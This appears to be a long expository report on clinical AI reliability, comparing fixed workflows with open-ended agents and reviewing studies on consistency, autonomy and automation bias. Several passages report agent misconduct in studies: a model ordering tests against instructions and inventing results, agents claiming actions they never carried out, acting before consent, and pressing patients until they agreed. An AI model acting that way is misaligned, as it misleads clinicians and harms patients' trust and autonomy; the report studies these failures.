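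Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same input, though in theory it shouldn't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change a long sum. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a paper from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that the main cause of the variation is changing server load. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of each batch, which varies with traffic, can change how the computer carries out the sums. A difference in the last decimal place usually has no effect, but if two candidate word-pieces are almost tied, it can reverse their order and so change all the text that follows. A patient's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The lab has published code that addresses the problem, but a clinic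 that rents a model over the internet can't install it on the supplier's servers.

In an agent, a small difference can also change which information the model sees next. In one run, it searches the letters first and finds the faxed potassium result. In another, it opens the medication list, finds the expected information and drafts the order. The later steps in each run are then based on different facts. In the fixed renewal workflow, variation can come only from the fields the model extracts.

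### How much answers vary on clinical cases

Several studies have given a model the same clinical case repeatedly. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, took 107 cases from a South Korean hospital's conference on cancers of the bile ducts and pancreas, where specialists from several departments agree on a treatment. They gave four models each case's written summary four times, each time in a new session, and asked them to choose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. Gemini 3 Pro's later answers differed from its first in 12.8 percent of comparisons, and GPT-4o's in 30.2 percent. The researchers used the consumer websites, which don't let users set the temperature. With GPT-5.2, the website also switched between a faster and a more deliberate version without showing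 which one had answered.

This instability affects accuracy figures too. The models agreed with the specialists in 48.6 to 72.9 percent of cases based on their first answers alone, and in 66.3 to 74.5 percent based on each model's most common answer. The model with the highest agreement also differed between the two measures. A test that asks each question only once may therefore rank models partly by luck.

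A newer model can be more accurate but less consistent. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, running each case ten times per model. The cases came from people who had described their symptoms online, and the models had to choose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's visit and self-care. The old gpt-3.5-turbo was never right on 49 percent of the cases and gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 11 percent. A later model, o4-mini-high, was never right on only 9 percent but gave mixed answers on 44 percent. It was sometimes right on many cases that the older model always got wrong, which raises average accuracy but makes any one answer harder to predict.

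GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, tested in January 2026, was more consistent than o4-mini-high but less accurate. Agreement between its repeated runs was 0.85, compared with 0.70 for o4-mini-high, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But it was right in only 52 percent of runs, compared with 69 percent for o4-mini-high. All but one of its 217 errors recommended more urgent care than the case needed. A clinic could plan for such errors because it would know their direction beforehand, although they would lead to many unnecessary appointments.

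Answers seem to vary less when the task is narrow. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a model sorted details of knee-replacement cases into set categories, and any two of its three runs agreed on 95.1 to 96.6 percent of the labels. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* tested models on four hospital dilemmas on which doctors themselves differ. When asked the same question five times, individual models changed their recommendation up to 40 percent of the time. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* found intermediate consistency, with identical results over three runs for 61 of 90 combinations of a case and a guideline.

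These percentages aren't directly comparable, because agreement between two runs is easier than agreement among three. Consistency also depends on the model. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites one study in which ChatGPT answered only 32 percent of repeated breast cancer questions with full consistency, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fully consistent on head and neck cancers. Still, the pattern supports giving models small, well-defined steps, although none of these studies gave the same model both kinds of task, which would be the proper test.

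Variation can also be useful, because a clinic could run a case several times and send it to a person whenever the answers disagree. This would catch unstable answers but miss every case that the model gets wrong in the same way each time. Combining the answers automatically is less promising. When Kopka and colleagues took the majority answer, accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Taking the least urgent answer raised accuracy by 4 points, because the models tended to exaggerate urgency. That rule could send home someone who needs an ambulance, but the study could hardly show this danger because only two of its 45 cases were emergencies.

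### How errors accumulate over a run

All of these studies repeated a single question, whereas an agent answers many questions in a row, most of which it generates itself. If each step independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, and the run succeeds only if every step is right, a 10-step run has about a 90 percent chance of success (0.99^10) and a 20-step run has about an 82 percent chance.

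The same calculation applies to a workflow that calls a model at every step. The renewal workflow does better because it needs the model for only one step, whereas an agent might make 20 decisions on the same request.

The 99 percent figure is illustrative, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. The table keeps average accuracy per step, before any correction, at 99 percent and changes the other assumptions.

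| Assumption about errors | 10 steps all right | 20 steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| No run ever contains more than one error | 90% | 80% |
| Errors are independent | 90% | 82% |
| Errors are independent, and the agent corrects half of them | 95% | 90% |
| Errors always strike every step of the same few runs | 99% | 99% |

Real errors tend to cluster because they share causes. For example, a chart with two contradictory medication lists can mislead an agent at several steps. The cancer cases that Jo and colleagues tested show similar clustering across models. All four models disagreed with the specialists in 17 of the 107 cases, or 16 percent. If their disagreements had been independent, all four would have disagreed with the specialists in at most 7 percent of cases, even if every model had disagreed as often as the worst one. The shared disagreements were more common in pancreatic tumors,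 in recurrent or already treated disease, and in cases where the specialists were unsure. For a given average accuracy per step, clustering concentrates errors in fewer runs, so the simple formula is too pessimistic.

Agents can also correct themselves. An agent that notices a missing potassium result can go back for it, while a fixed workflow does so only where a designer has provided for it. But Qi and colleagues warn that an uncorrected early error can do more damage in an agent, because later actions build on it. This makes the consequences of an error harder to bound, though it doesn't change the chance that a run contains one.

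### Two systems that are each right 90 percent of the time

Two systems could each handle 90 percent of renewal requests correctly but fail in different ways. One might fail at random, so every request has a 10 percent chance of going wrong on each run. The other might always fail on the same tenth of requests, perhaps those that depend on a scanned letter.

If a tester runs every request eight times, the system that fails at random gets all eight runs right for 43 percent of requests (0.9 to the eighth power), while the system with fixed failures does so for 90 percent.

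Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score. For each task, they take the share of successful runs, p, and calculate (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then average over all tasks. The random system would score 0.64 and the other 1, despite their equal accuracy. With few runs per task, however, the score overstates an erratic agent's consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

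The two systems make the same number of errors on average but distribute them differently. If the eight runs are eight yearly renewals, the random system fails 57 percent of patients at least once, while the other fails the same tenth of patients every year. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a fixed, identifiable set of failures because developers can investigate it and add guardrails. In the clinic, staff could handle every request with a scanned letter themselves. But until someone identifies the pattern, the same patients get the wrong result each time.

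### Counting the possible paths

A tester can try every path through a small workflow. Six yes-or-no checks allow at most 64 combinations of results (2^6). If any failed check ends the automatic path, as most do in the renewal example, the path can end in only seven ways: at one of the six checks, or after passing all of them.

An agent that chooses six times among ten tools has a million (10⁶) possible sequences. Testing each one once, at one test a minute, would take nearly two years. This count leaves out the different inputs the agent could give each tool, and one test per sequence is too few if the same request can lead to a different sequence on another run.

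Both numbers are maximums, and the million exaggerates the practical difficulty because most sequences of tools make no sense and a competent agent will probably reuse a small number of them. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents took similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the sequence of those actions. This variation is harmless for some tasks, but the sequence can be decisive for a renewal, because checking the potassium after sending the order is too late. Testing the common sequences is feasible, but it reveals little about a rare one that ends with the agent sending a wrong order.

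Limiting the agent to three tools instead of ten cuts the number of possible sequences of six choices from a million to 729. The fixed workflow's 64 combinations cover its rules but not the patient's message, which can take endless forms. Testing all 64 therefore doesn't show how often the model will overlook the dizziness.

### How far newer models have narrowed the gap

Rabanser and colleagues provide the best measurements of whole agent runs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds under set policies. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the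 rest. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. It also faced five rewordings of each task, simulated tool failures and changes in data formats.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the airline tasks may make consistent behavior easier because they are more structured, but say that task difficulty or the testing method could also explain the difference. If the structure is the reason, the result indirectly supports restricting an agent's choices.

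Progress was uneven across these properties. Newer models were better calibrated and broke far fewer rules, and most models coped well with failing tools. Consistency remained low, and many models still did worse after a casual rewording of the task, though the latest did somewhat better. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence ratings separate its correct answers from its wrong ones, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. An agent's overall confidence may therefore be about right even when its ratings don't show which open-ended tasks it got wrong, and a clinic would most want it to stop on those tasks.

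Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues' explanation is that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so they vary more in which one they use. Greater ability might then make an agent harder to predict until every way it uses succeeds. The researchers accept that an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks.

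Clinical studies offer mixed evidence on whether newer models are more consistent. GPT-4o, the oldest model that Jo and colleagues tested, was also the least stable. Kopka and colleagues saw no clear trend across 22 models. GPT-5 gave less consistent answers than gpt-3.5-turbo, but GPT-5.2 was more consistent than GPT-5.

None of this measures an open-ended clinical agent directly. Rabanser and colleagues included no medical tasks, tested only one agent design on each set of tasks, and used another model to judge rule violations. Running the agents at temperature zero may also have made them look more consistent than they are in normal use. Fan and colleagues' review of medical agents found that studies mostly report accuracy and less consistently assess whether an agent chose the right tools or recovered from errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that testers should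 examine the whole run and not just its result, because an agent's reliability depends on how it acts throughout the task. Looking only at the result would miss, for example, an agent that renewed the right drug without checking the patient's potassium and was correct by luck.

### The study behind the 14 percent figure

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues write that agents that rarely invented facts when working alone did so at rates approaching 14 percent once developers had joined them into pipelines. This figure appears in the debate as evidence against medical agents, but the original finding, in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025), is narrower.

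Bedi and colleagues used the hospital records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain, all of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or inflamed pouches in the colon. They split diagnosis into three tasks: requesting tests, labeling lab values as high, normal or low, and ranking the possible diagnoses. They used half of the cases to find the best model for each task. They then joined these models into a "Best of Breed" pipeline and compared it with 25 other pipelines and eight single models on 1,190 new cases.

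The pipeline of winners diagnosed 67.7 percent of patients correctly, compared with 77.4 percent for the best pipeline, and was more accurate than only two of the other 25 pipelines. It also invented test results in 165 cases (13.87 percent), compared with five (0.42 percent) for the best pipeline.

GPT-4o, which requested the tests, sometimes handed the case to Gemini 2.0 Flash for diagnosis before it had essential information such as a scan. Gemini then tried to order tests itself, against its instructions, and made up the results. In the best pipeline, Gemini requested the tests and labeled the lab values, and GPT-4o made the diagnosis.

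The 14 percent figure comes from one combination of models, now old, and the error analysis compares it with another pipeline rather than with the same models working alone. More importantly, both pipelines followed a fixed sequence: a model chose which tests to request, but ordinary program logic controlled which task came next. The result therefore can't show that open-ended agents invent more information than workflows do. If anything, it is evidence against the assumption that a fixed order of steps makes a system reliable.

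It also shows that combining good components doesn't guarantee a good system. Across all the systems, efficiency in choosing tests had practically no correlation with diagnostic accuracy. A hospital that buys the best product for each step still has to test the complete chain on its own cases. A fixed sequence does make fabricated test results easier to catch, though. Every genuine result passed through a single retrieval step, so a few lines of code could reject any diagnosis that cited a result that didn't come from the record.

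### When a predictable system is unsafe

Suppose the programmer of the renewal workflow types the potassium limit as 6.5 instead of 5.5. The workflow now passes the patient with a reading of 5.9, along with everyone else between the two numbers. If the clinic sees 100 such patients in a year, the workflow passes all 100 at this step, while an agent that overlooked one high reading in ten would pass about ten. In this case the workflow would do far more harm than the agent, even though it is far more predictable.

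Its consistency could even delay discovery of the error. Similar patients would get similar results, so staff would have less reason to be suspicious, and repeating a test would only give the same wrong answer.

The workflow's error is easy to find and correct once somebody looks for it. A single test case with a potassium of 6.0 exposes it, changing one number corrects it, and the log lists every patient affected. The agent's lapse occurs in only one run in ten, so a tester would need to run the same case 29 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Correcting it is also less certain, because a new instruction to the model may reduce the lapses without ending them.

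A predictable system is therefore easier to make safe, provided that people test it against answers they have worked out independently and keep checking the results. But predictability doesn't limit how bad a failure can be. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent.

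The short list of permitted actions is mostly what limits the damage in the renewal workflow. An agent restricted to the same actions would have the same protection, even if nobody could predict the order in which it would take them.

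## What capability is lost by restricting the system?

Restricting a clinical AI system to fixed steps removes its ability to handle anything its designers did not foresee. In the renewal example, the workflow can at best pass the patient's message about dizziness to a nurse. Critics of restriction argue that such patients are common and that the nurses and doctors who would have to take over are scarce.

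### Patients whose illnesses interact

Designers usually write rules for one condition at a time, but many patients have several. Suppose the patient also has heart failure, and her potassium has risen slightly above the limit. Reducing her lisinopril dose would help lower her potassium but could weaken her heart failure treatment. Separate rules for the two problems would conflict, and nobody could write a rule for every combination, since even ten conditions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The workflow avoids the conflict by sending all such patients to a clinician.

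*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, began with rule-based support, building decision trees for some common conditions into its record system in 2019 and 2020. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40 percent to over 90 percent, although Penda was running other quality programs at the same time. But the trees covered too few of the situations that clinicians met each day, and weaknesses remained in history taking, diagnosis and treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in other low- and middle-income countries, where rule-based tools improved adherence but rigid logic and heavy data entry limited their effect.

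Rules can also send a lot of work back to staff. In Mayo Clinic's renewal project, for example, more than half of the requests failed the check, but clinicians approved most of those anyway. Some of these patients may still have needed the missing blood test, so the checks may have been useful, but a more flexible system might have settled many of the requests without a clinician.

### The argument for AI without physicians

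The most prominent recent case for giving clinical AI more freedom is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 *JAMA* viewpoint by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, both of the University of Pennsylvania, with Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that in five cognitive tasks, AI alone is likely to do better than physicians, and physicians who try to correct it will probably make the results worse. The tasks are getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030.

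Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in this outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online company that treats patients with AI and, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* criticizes the journal for listing the authors' backgrounds without warning readers how biased the article could be. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he finds the central claim plausible. The Khoslas' interests are a good reason to examine the evidence closely, though they don't make the claim false.

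Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes four of the studies that the viewpoint relies on:

- AMIE, the Google system that preceded g-AMIE, interviewed actors in 159 simulated consultations. Physicians rated its questions about the main complaint favorably 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for human doctors.
- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of a 302-case subset.
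- Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator worked through 56 difficult cases with a budget of $8,000. It was right about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1 percent lower cost per case, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- In a randomized trial from 2023, patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

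All four studies compare AI with doctors, so they don't measure what a system gains by choosing its own steps. People can write down rules for raising an insulin dose toward a target, so the insulin trial supports removing routine approval more than it supports an open-ended agent. The authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and they cite a few studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features. Those results count against the argument from unusual patients, because they suggest that AI may do worst on the same cases as fixed rules.

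Physicians who replied to the viewpoint concentrated on the lack of real patients. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the claim "remains unproven". John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that not all of them supported the viewpoint. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji argues that doing better at a measurable task, such as following a guideline, doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Some comparisons do use real cases. In one, OpenAI's older o1-preview model reached the right or a very close diagnosis in 67 percent of 76 emergency cases, compared with 55 and 50 percent for two doctors, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*. But the model worked from notes that a nurse had already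 written.

### Getting the facts from the patient

Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at UCSF, accepts that AI often beats doctors once someone has assembled the facts. His disagreement with the viewpoint, which he continues in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), is partly about whether AI can gather those facts itself. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed cases much less accurately when laypeople described them than when it received the written case.

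Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms. A participant who read that a patient had the worst headache of their life might tell the AI only about a "bad headache". The objection is fair, but the AMIE study used actors as patients, so it doesn't show how sick people describe their own symptoms either.

Their better evidence is a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits. An AI held a structured online chat with each patient and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's advice then saw the patient and made the final recommendation. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists the limits of what appears to be the same study: the visits were virtual urgent care for simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and the AI gave no advice in 21 percent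 of cases because its confidence was too low.

The system in the study used a structured chat, covered a short list of complaints and had a rule for staying silent, so the study suggests that a fairly restricted system can give good advice on common problems. It doesn't test whether an AI could handle a patient with five illnesses and a vague complaint, where freedom to choose the next question should matter most.

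Wachter also objects that accuracy leaves out much of what doctors do, such as explaining a poor prognosis. He compares doctors to doormen, who kept their jobs in expensive buildings after automatic doors arrived because they also take in parcels and listen to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doctors, unlike doormen, make deadly mistakes.

### Fixed steps and free choice on the same task

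To measure how much capability is lost when a model must follow fixed steps, researchers have to give the same model the same task with and without the freedom to choose its steps. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of patient records, comes close to this. It compares three conditions: a single model call with the relevant part of the chart in the prompt, an agent given the same material, and an agent that has to find the material itself. This separates the effect of working in a loop from the effect of searching.

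The single call scored 0.07 to 0.15 higher than the best agent condition on summarizing and 0.02 to 0.19 higher on retrieving facts. On stating the reason for a scan, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.20 lower as an agent, while GPT 5.3 and Mistral Large scored about the same either way. Agents helped most when the task was mostly gathering information across a long record. However, the single call had an advantage because someone had already selected the relevant material. A hospital can select that material with ordinary code only if it knows beforehand where the information will be.

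*Ascent* (2026) found a large benefit from giving the system more freedom on another task, answering questions from clinical databases. A fixed pipeline that made three tool calls per question got about half the answers right. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek did better by 26.7 percentage points on the database's own layout and by 20.4 points on OMOP, a standard layout for health data, probably because an agent can look at the result of a failed query and write a better one. In one setup, however, Sonnet 5 made about nine tool calls per question and took 565 seconds on the database's own layout, compared with 231 seconds for the pipeline. The comparison also included only one fixed pipeline, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

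In *Ascent*, giving the system more freedom did not consistently improve accuracy further. Without specialized database tools, Sonnet 5 worked more directly and was about as accurate, but it made 1.5 to 2.1 times as many calls. Adding a reflection stage to the agent raised accuracy on the database's own layout from 75 to 83 percent in one software framework but left it at 79 percent in another.

For a single well-defined action, tight restriction may not reduce capability. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) used software to turn each request into multiple-choice questions, with options taken only from the request and the tool's schema. The model picks an option and never writes text. On 1,952 requests involving 157 imaging and biomedical tools, the best restricted agent chose the right tool, or correctly declined, 97.0 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent for the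 best of 18 ordinary LLM setups. Between 5.5 and 19.7 percent of the ordinary agents' calls contained invented content. The restricted agent's design prevents this, though it can still pick the wrong option. The comparison included only LLMs that ran locally, not the large models that companies offer only over the internet.

Some comparisons do not test agents in the situation where they should be most useful. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) tested scripted automation against an agent on a laboratory's web portal. The agent found 92.96 percent of the relevant items in one round and 100 percent in a later one, and the researchers could not explain the improvement. Scripts typically break when a website changes its layout, but this portal's layout stayed the same, so the study did not test whether the agent could adapt to such a change.

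A freer agent can also do much more work without producing more usable results. *ClinLens* (2026) tested agents on analyzing patients' records over time and checked both their answers and their methods. Claude Code, a general programming agent, got 21.3 percent of answers right, compared with 15.0 percent for SelfDebug, a simpler setup. Claude Code used 16 times as many tokens, yet both had the same share of answers with a valid method, about 8 percent. Many of the other correct answers were right by luck, because the agent had analyzed the wrong set of clinical events or built an inadequate prediction model.

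*The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) shows that finding the right pages may not be the hard part of turning long clinical trial protocols into structured data. When agents reconstructed timelines, every agent opened at least 98.3 percent of the pages it needed, but none recovered more than 23.2 percent of the scheduled encounters. More expensive agents didn't reliably score higher. On tables of trial activities, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.7 percent at $0.85 per document, about three points below GPT-6 Astra, which cost $2.13. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $4.49 and scored 54.7 percent, even though it had found more of the required pages than any other agent.

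These results suggest that letting a system choose its own steps helps when the result of one step determines what the next should be, as in querying an unfamiliar database or following a long illness through many documents. When the inputs and their order are known, as in comparing a potassium value with a limit or summarizing a selected note, this freedom mostly adds cost and variation. In the renewal example, an agent could help with the dizziness but would not improve the potassium check.

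None of these studies compared a fixed workflow with an open-ended agent, both using the same model, in the care of real patients. Fan and colleagues reviewed research up to July 2026 and found limited clinical evidence for medical agents of any kind. Any claim that giving these systems more freedom would improve or worsen patients' health is therefore an extrapolation.

### How agents fail in simulated care

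Agents can now complete many routine tasks in simulation. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), where agents deal directly with simulated patients, GPT-5.4 passed 98 percent of the workflow accuracy tests, the other leading GPT and Claude models passed 97 to 98 percent, and the weakest agent passed 58 percent.

A fixed workflow would prevent many of the remaining errors. Some weaker agents acted before the patient had agreed. Two Qwen models reported completing actions they had never carried out. Some Claude-based agents booked appointments for July 3 and then told patients they were on July 2. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code would copy the date from the booking into the message.

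*CHI-Bench* (2026) uses longer tasks with many policies to follow and classifies 5,886 failed attempts. It didn't test fixed workflows, so the last column of this table is an inference from how such workflows operate.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Would fixed steps help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical or protocol judgment | 35.4% | Only if a rule can replace the judgment |
| Required final action never taken | 23.3% | Yes, code takes the action or alerts staff |
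| Stuck, looping, closed too early or refused to act | 15.6% | Mostly, code can pass the case to a person |
| Policy misread | 13.2% | Partly, where code can apply the policy |
| Faulty tool use | 10.7% | Mostly, code makes the calls |
| Invented information | 0.8% | Only where code can check the source |

Faults in the test software caused the other 1.0 percent. Missing final actions and faulty tool use, which make up about a third of the failures, are errors in carrying out the process rather than in medical judgment. An agent's design can make early stopping more likely. In *PhysicianBench*, for example, a run ends as soon as the model replies without calling a tool, even if it still has an order to place.

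The researchers also found 337 failures in which an agent sought consent improperly. A patient declined to join a care program, and the agent kept rewording and widening the offer until the patient said yes. A workflow could end the conversation after the first refusal. The shares are calculated only from failed attempts, so they don't measure how often agents fail overall.

### What a model can do inside a fixed step

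Penda's later tool, AI Consult, shows that a model can cover far more than a decision tree without choosing any steps. Code runs the model, GPT-4o, whenever a clinician finishes an important field in the record, such as the diagnosis or medications. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green needs no response. Clinicians can choose whether to open a yellow alert, but they must read a red one before continuing. The model can comment on any illness, but it can't order a test or change a prescription.

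Much of the design work concerned timing. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for advice, and did so in only about 60 percent of visits. The developers then tried running the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse.

In 2025, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 32 percent fewer errors in history taking, 16 percent fewer in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Independent physicians rated the visits from the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write better notes could improve the ratings more than the care. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

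In a 2025 randomized trial, Agweyu and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers, who practice after a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent. But the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

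Experts who reviewed records from 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. The trial found no detectable difference in correct antibiotic use or treatment for high blood pressure. The experts judged 4.2 percent of 1,000 red-alert outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial was too small to detect modest changes in deaths or hospital admissions. The researchers estimate that detecting them would take more than 100,000 patients.

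This supports Ranji's warning about measuring tasks instead of health, but it doesn't show that the tool is useless, because an average can hide rare cases with large benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports on a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in a baby's chest and credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer him. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One story can't show how often this happens, but a decision tree for common conditions would probably miss a case like this.

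The tool cost about four cents per patient. Neither study let the AI choose its steps or treat anyone itself, so the studies can't show what more freedom would have added. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that the results may not apply in richer countries, where care is already better.

### The cost of waiting for a person

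Restriction has a further drawback when no clinician is available to take the cases the software passes on. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* adds that health workers there often have short training and little access to mentoring, and that many leave their jobs or emigrate.

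AI Consult does little about this shortage, because a clinician still sees every patient. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes with or without it. Better visits can still save lives, because in low- and middle-income countries 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system.

Treating patients whom no clinician has time to see would require some software to act without a clinician's approval, but that software wouldn't necessarily have to choose its own steps. A fixed workflow that renewed the simplest prescriptions by itself would save clinicians as much time on those requests as an agent would. Letting the model choose the steps would save more time only on requests that fixed rules can't settle.

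The acceptable error rate also depends on what care the patient would otherwise get. Wachter expects the best care to come from physicians with AI and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class". Replacing a good doctor with a mediocre AI would be a loss for the patient, but the same AI might help someone who has no other care. Emanuel and Baker-Butler point out that the comparison should include doctors' errors, and cite an estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. In his interview with Southwick, Emanuel also concedes that nobody knows exactly how often doctors fail to diagnose patients properly.

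A clinic can compare the harm from delay with the harm from errors. Suppose it receives 1,000 renewal requests and its workflow sends 540 to staff, roughly the share that failed Mayo's check. If 5 percent of those patients run out of tablets while they wait, 27 people have a gap in treatment. An agent that settled every request immediately would prevent all 27 gaps, and it would do less harm overall if it made fewer than 27 additional errors of equal seriousness, or 2.7 percent of requests. If staff worked faster and only 0.5 percent of the waiting patients ran out, that limit would drop to about 0.3 percent.

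These figures are invented. A few days without tablets may be much less serious than a year on the wrong dose, which would lower the limit further. The clinic could also prevent many of the gaps without an agent, by using a fixed rule like UCSF's, which gives overdue patients a short supply to keep them on treatment until a clinician can look at the case.

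## Does a clinician's approval make the system safe?

A clinician's approval makes a system safer only if the clinician notices its errors and seldom replaces right answers with wrong ones. In experiments, doctors often miss errors and overrule correct answers, although the results vary widely with the task and with how the software presents its output. The refill workflow also relies on this check, because the clinician's reading of the draft order is the last safeguard before the order reaches the pharmacy.

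### What the check depends on

In the earlier example, the software drafted an order for the patient's old lisinopril dose of 20 mg, although a hospital letter had halved it. The clinician can catch the error only if the approval screen shows her the letter, and she has time to read it and knows the drug well enough to see why the change matters. She also needs the authority to reject the draft without a manager treating every rejection as a delay. If any of these is missing, her approval does not make this patient safer.

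The error must also be visible to the clinician. A mistaken draft for 20 mg is harder to notice than one for 200 mg if it looks just like the order she approved last year. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine's output when it is harder to verify. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure also make deference more likely, and no known measure reliably removes it.

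Researchers call this tendency automation bias. It includes accepting a wrong output and overlooking a problem that the software didn't flag. For example, a clinician might stop checking patients' messages for signs of dizziness because the software normally flags them, and then miss one that it fails to flag.

### How often doctors accept wrong advice

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary from the law firm Cooley, points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Newer medical experiments offer better evidence.

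The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
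|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced groups did better, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The study did not test a real product, and the researchers made wrong suggestions far more common than a hospital would tolerate.

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a similar test with LLM advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports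 an average score of 73.3 percent with the planted errors and 84.9 percent without them. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average includes the three cases with good advice. If the whole effect came from the other three, as seems likely, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who did may have been larger still. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone.

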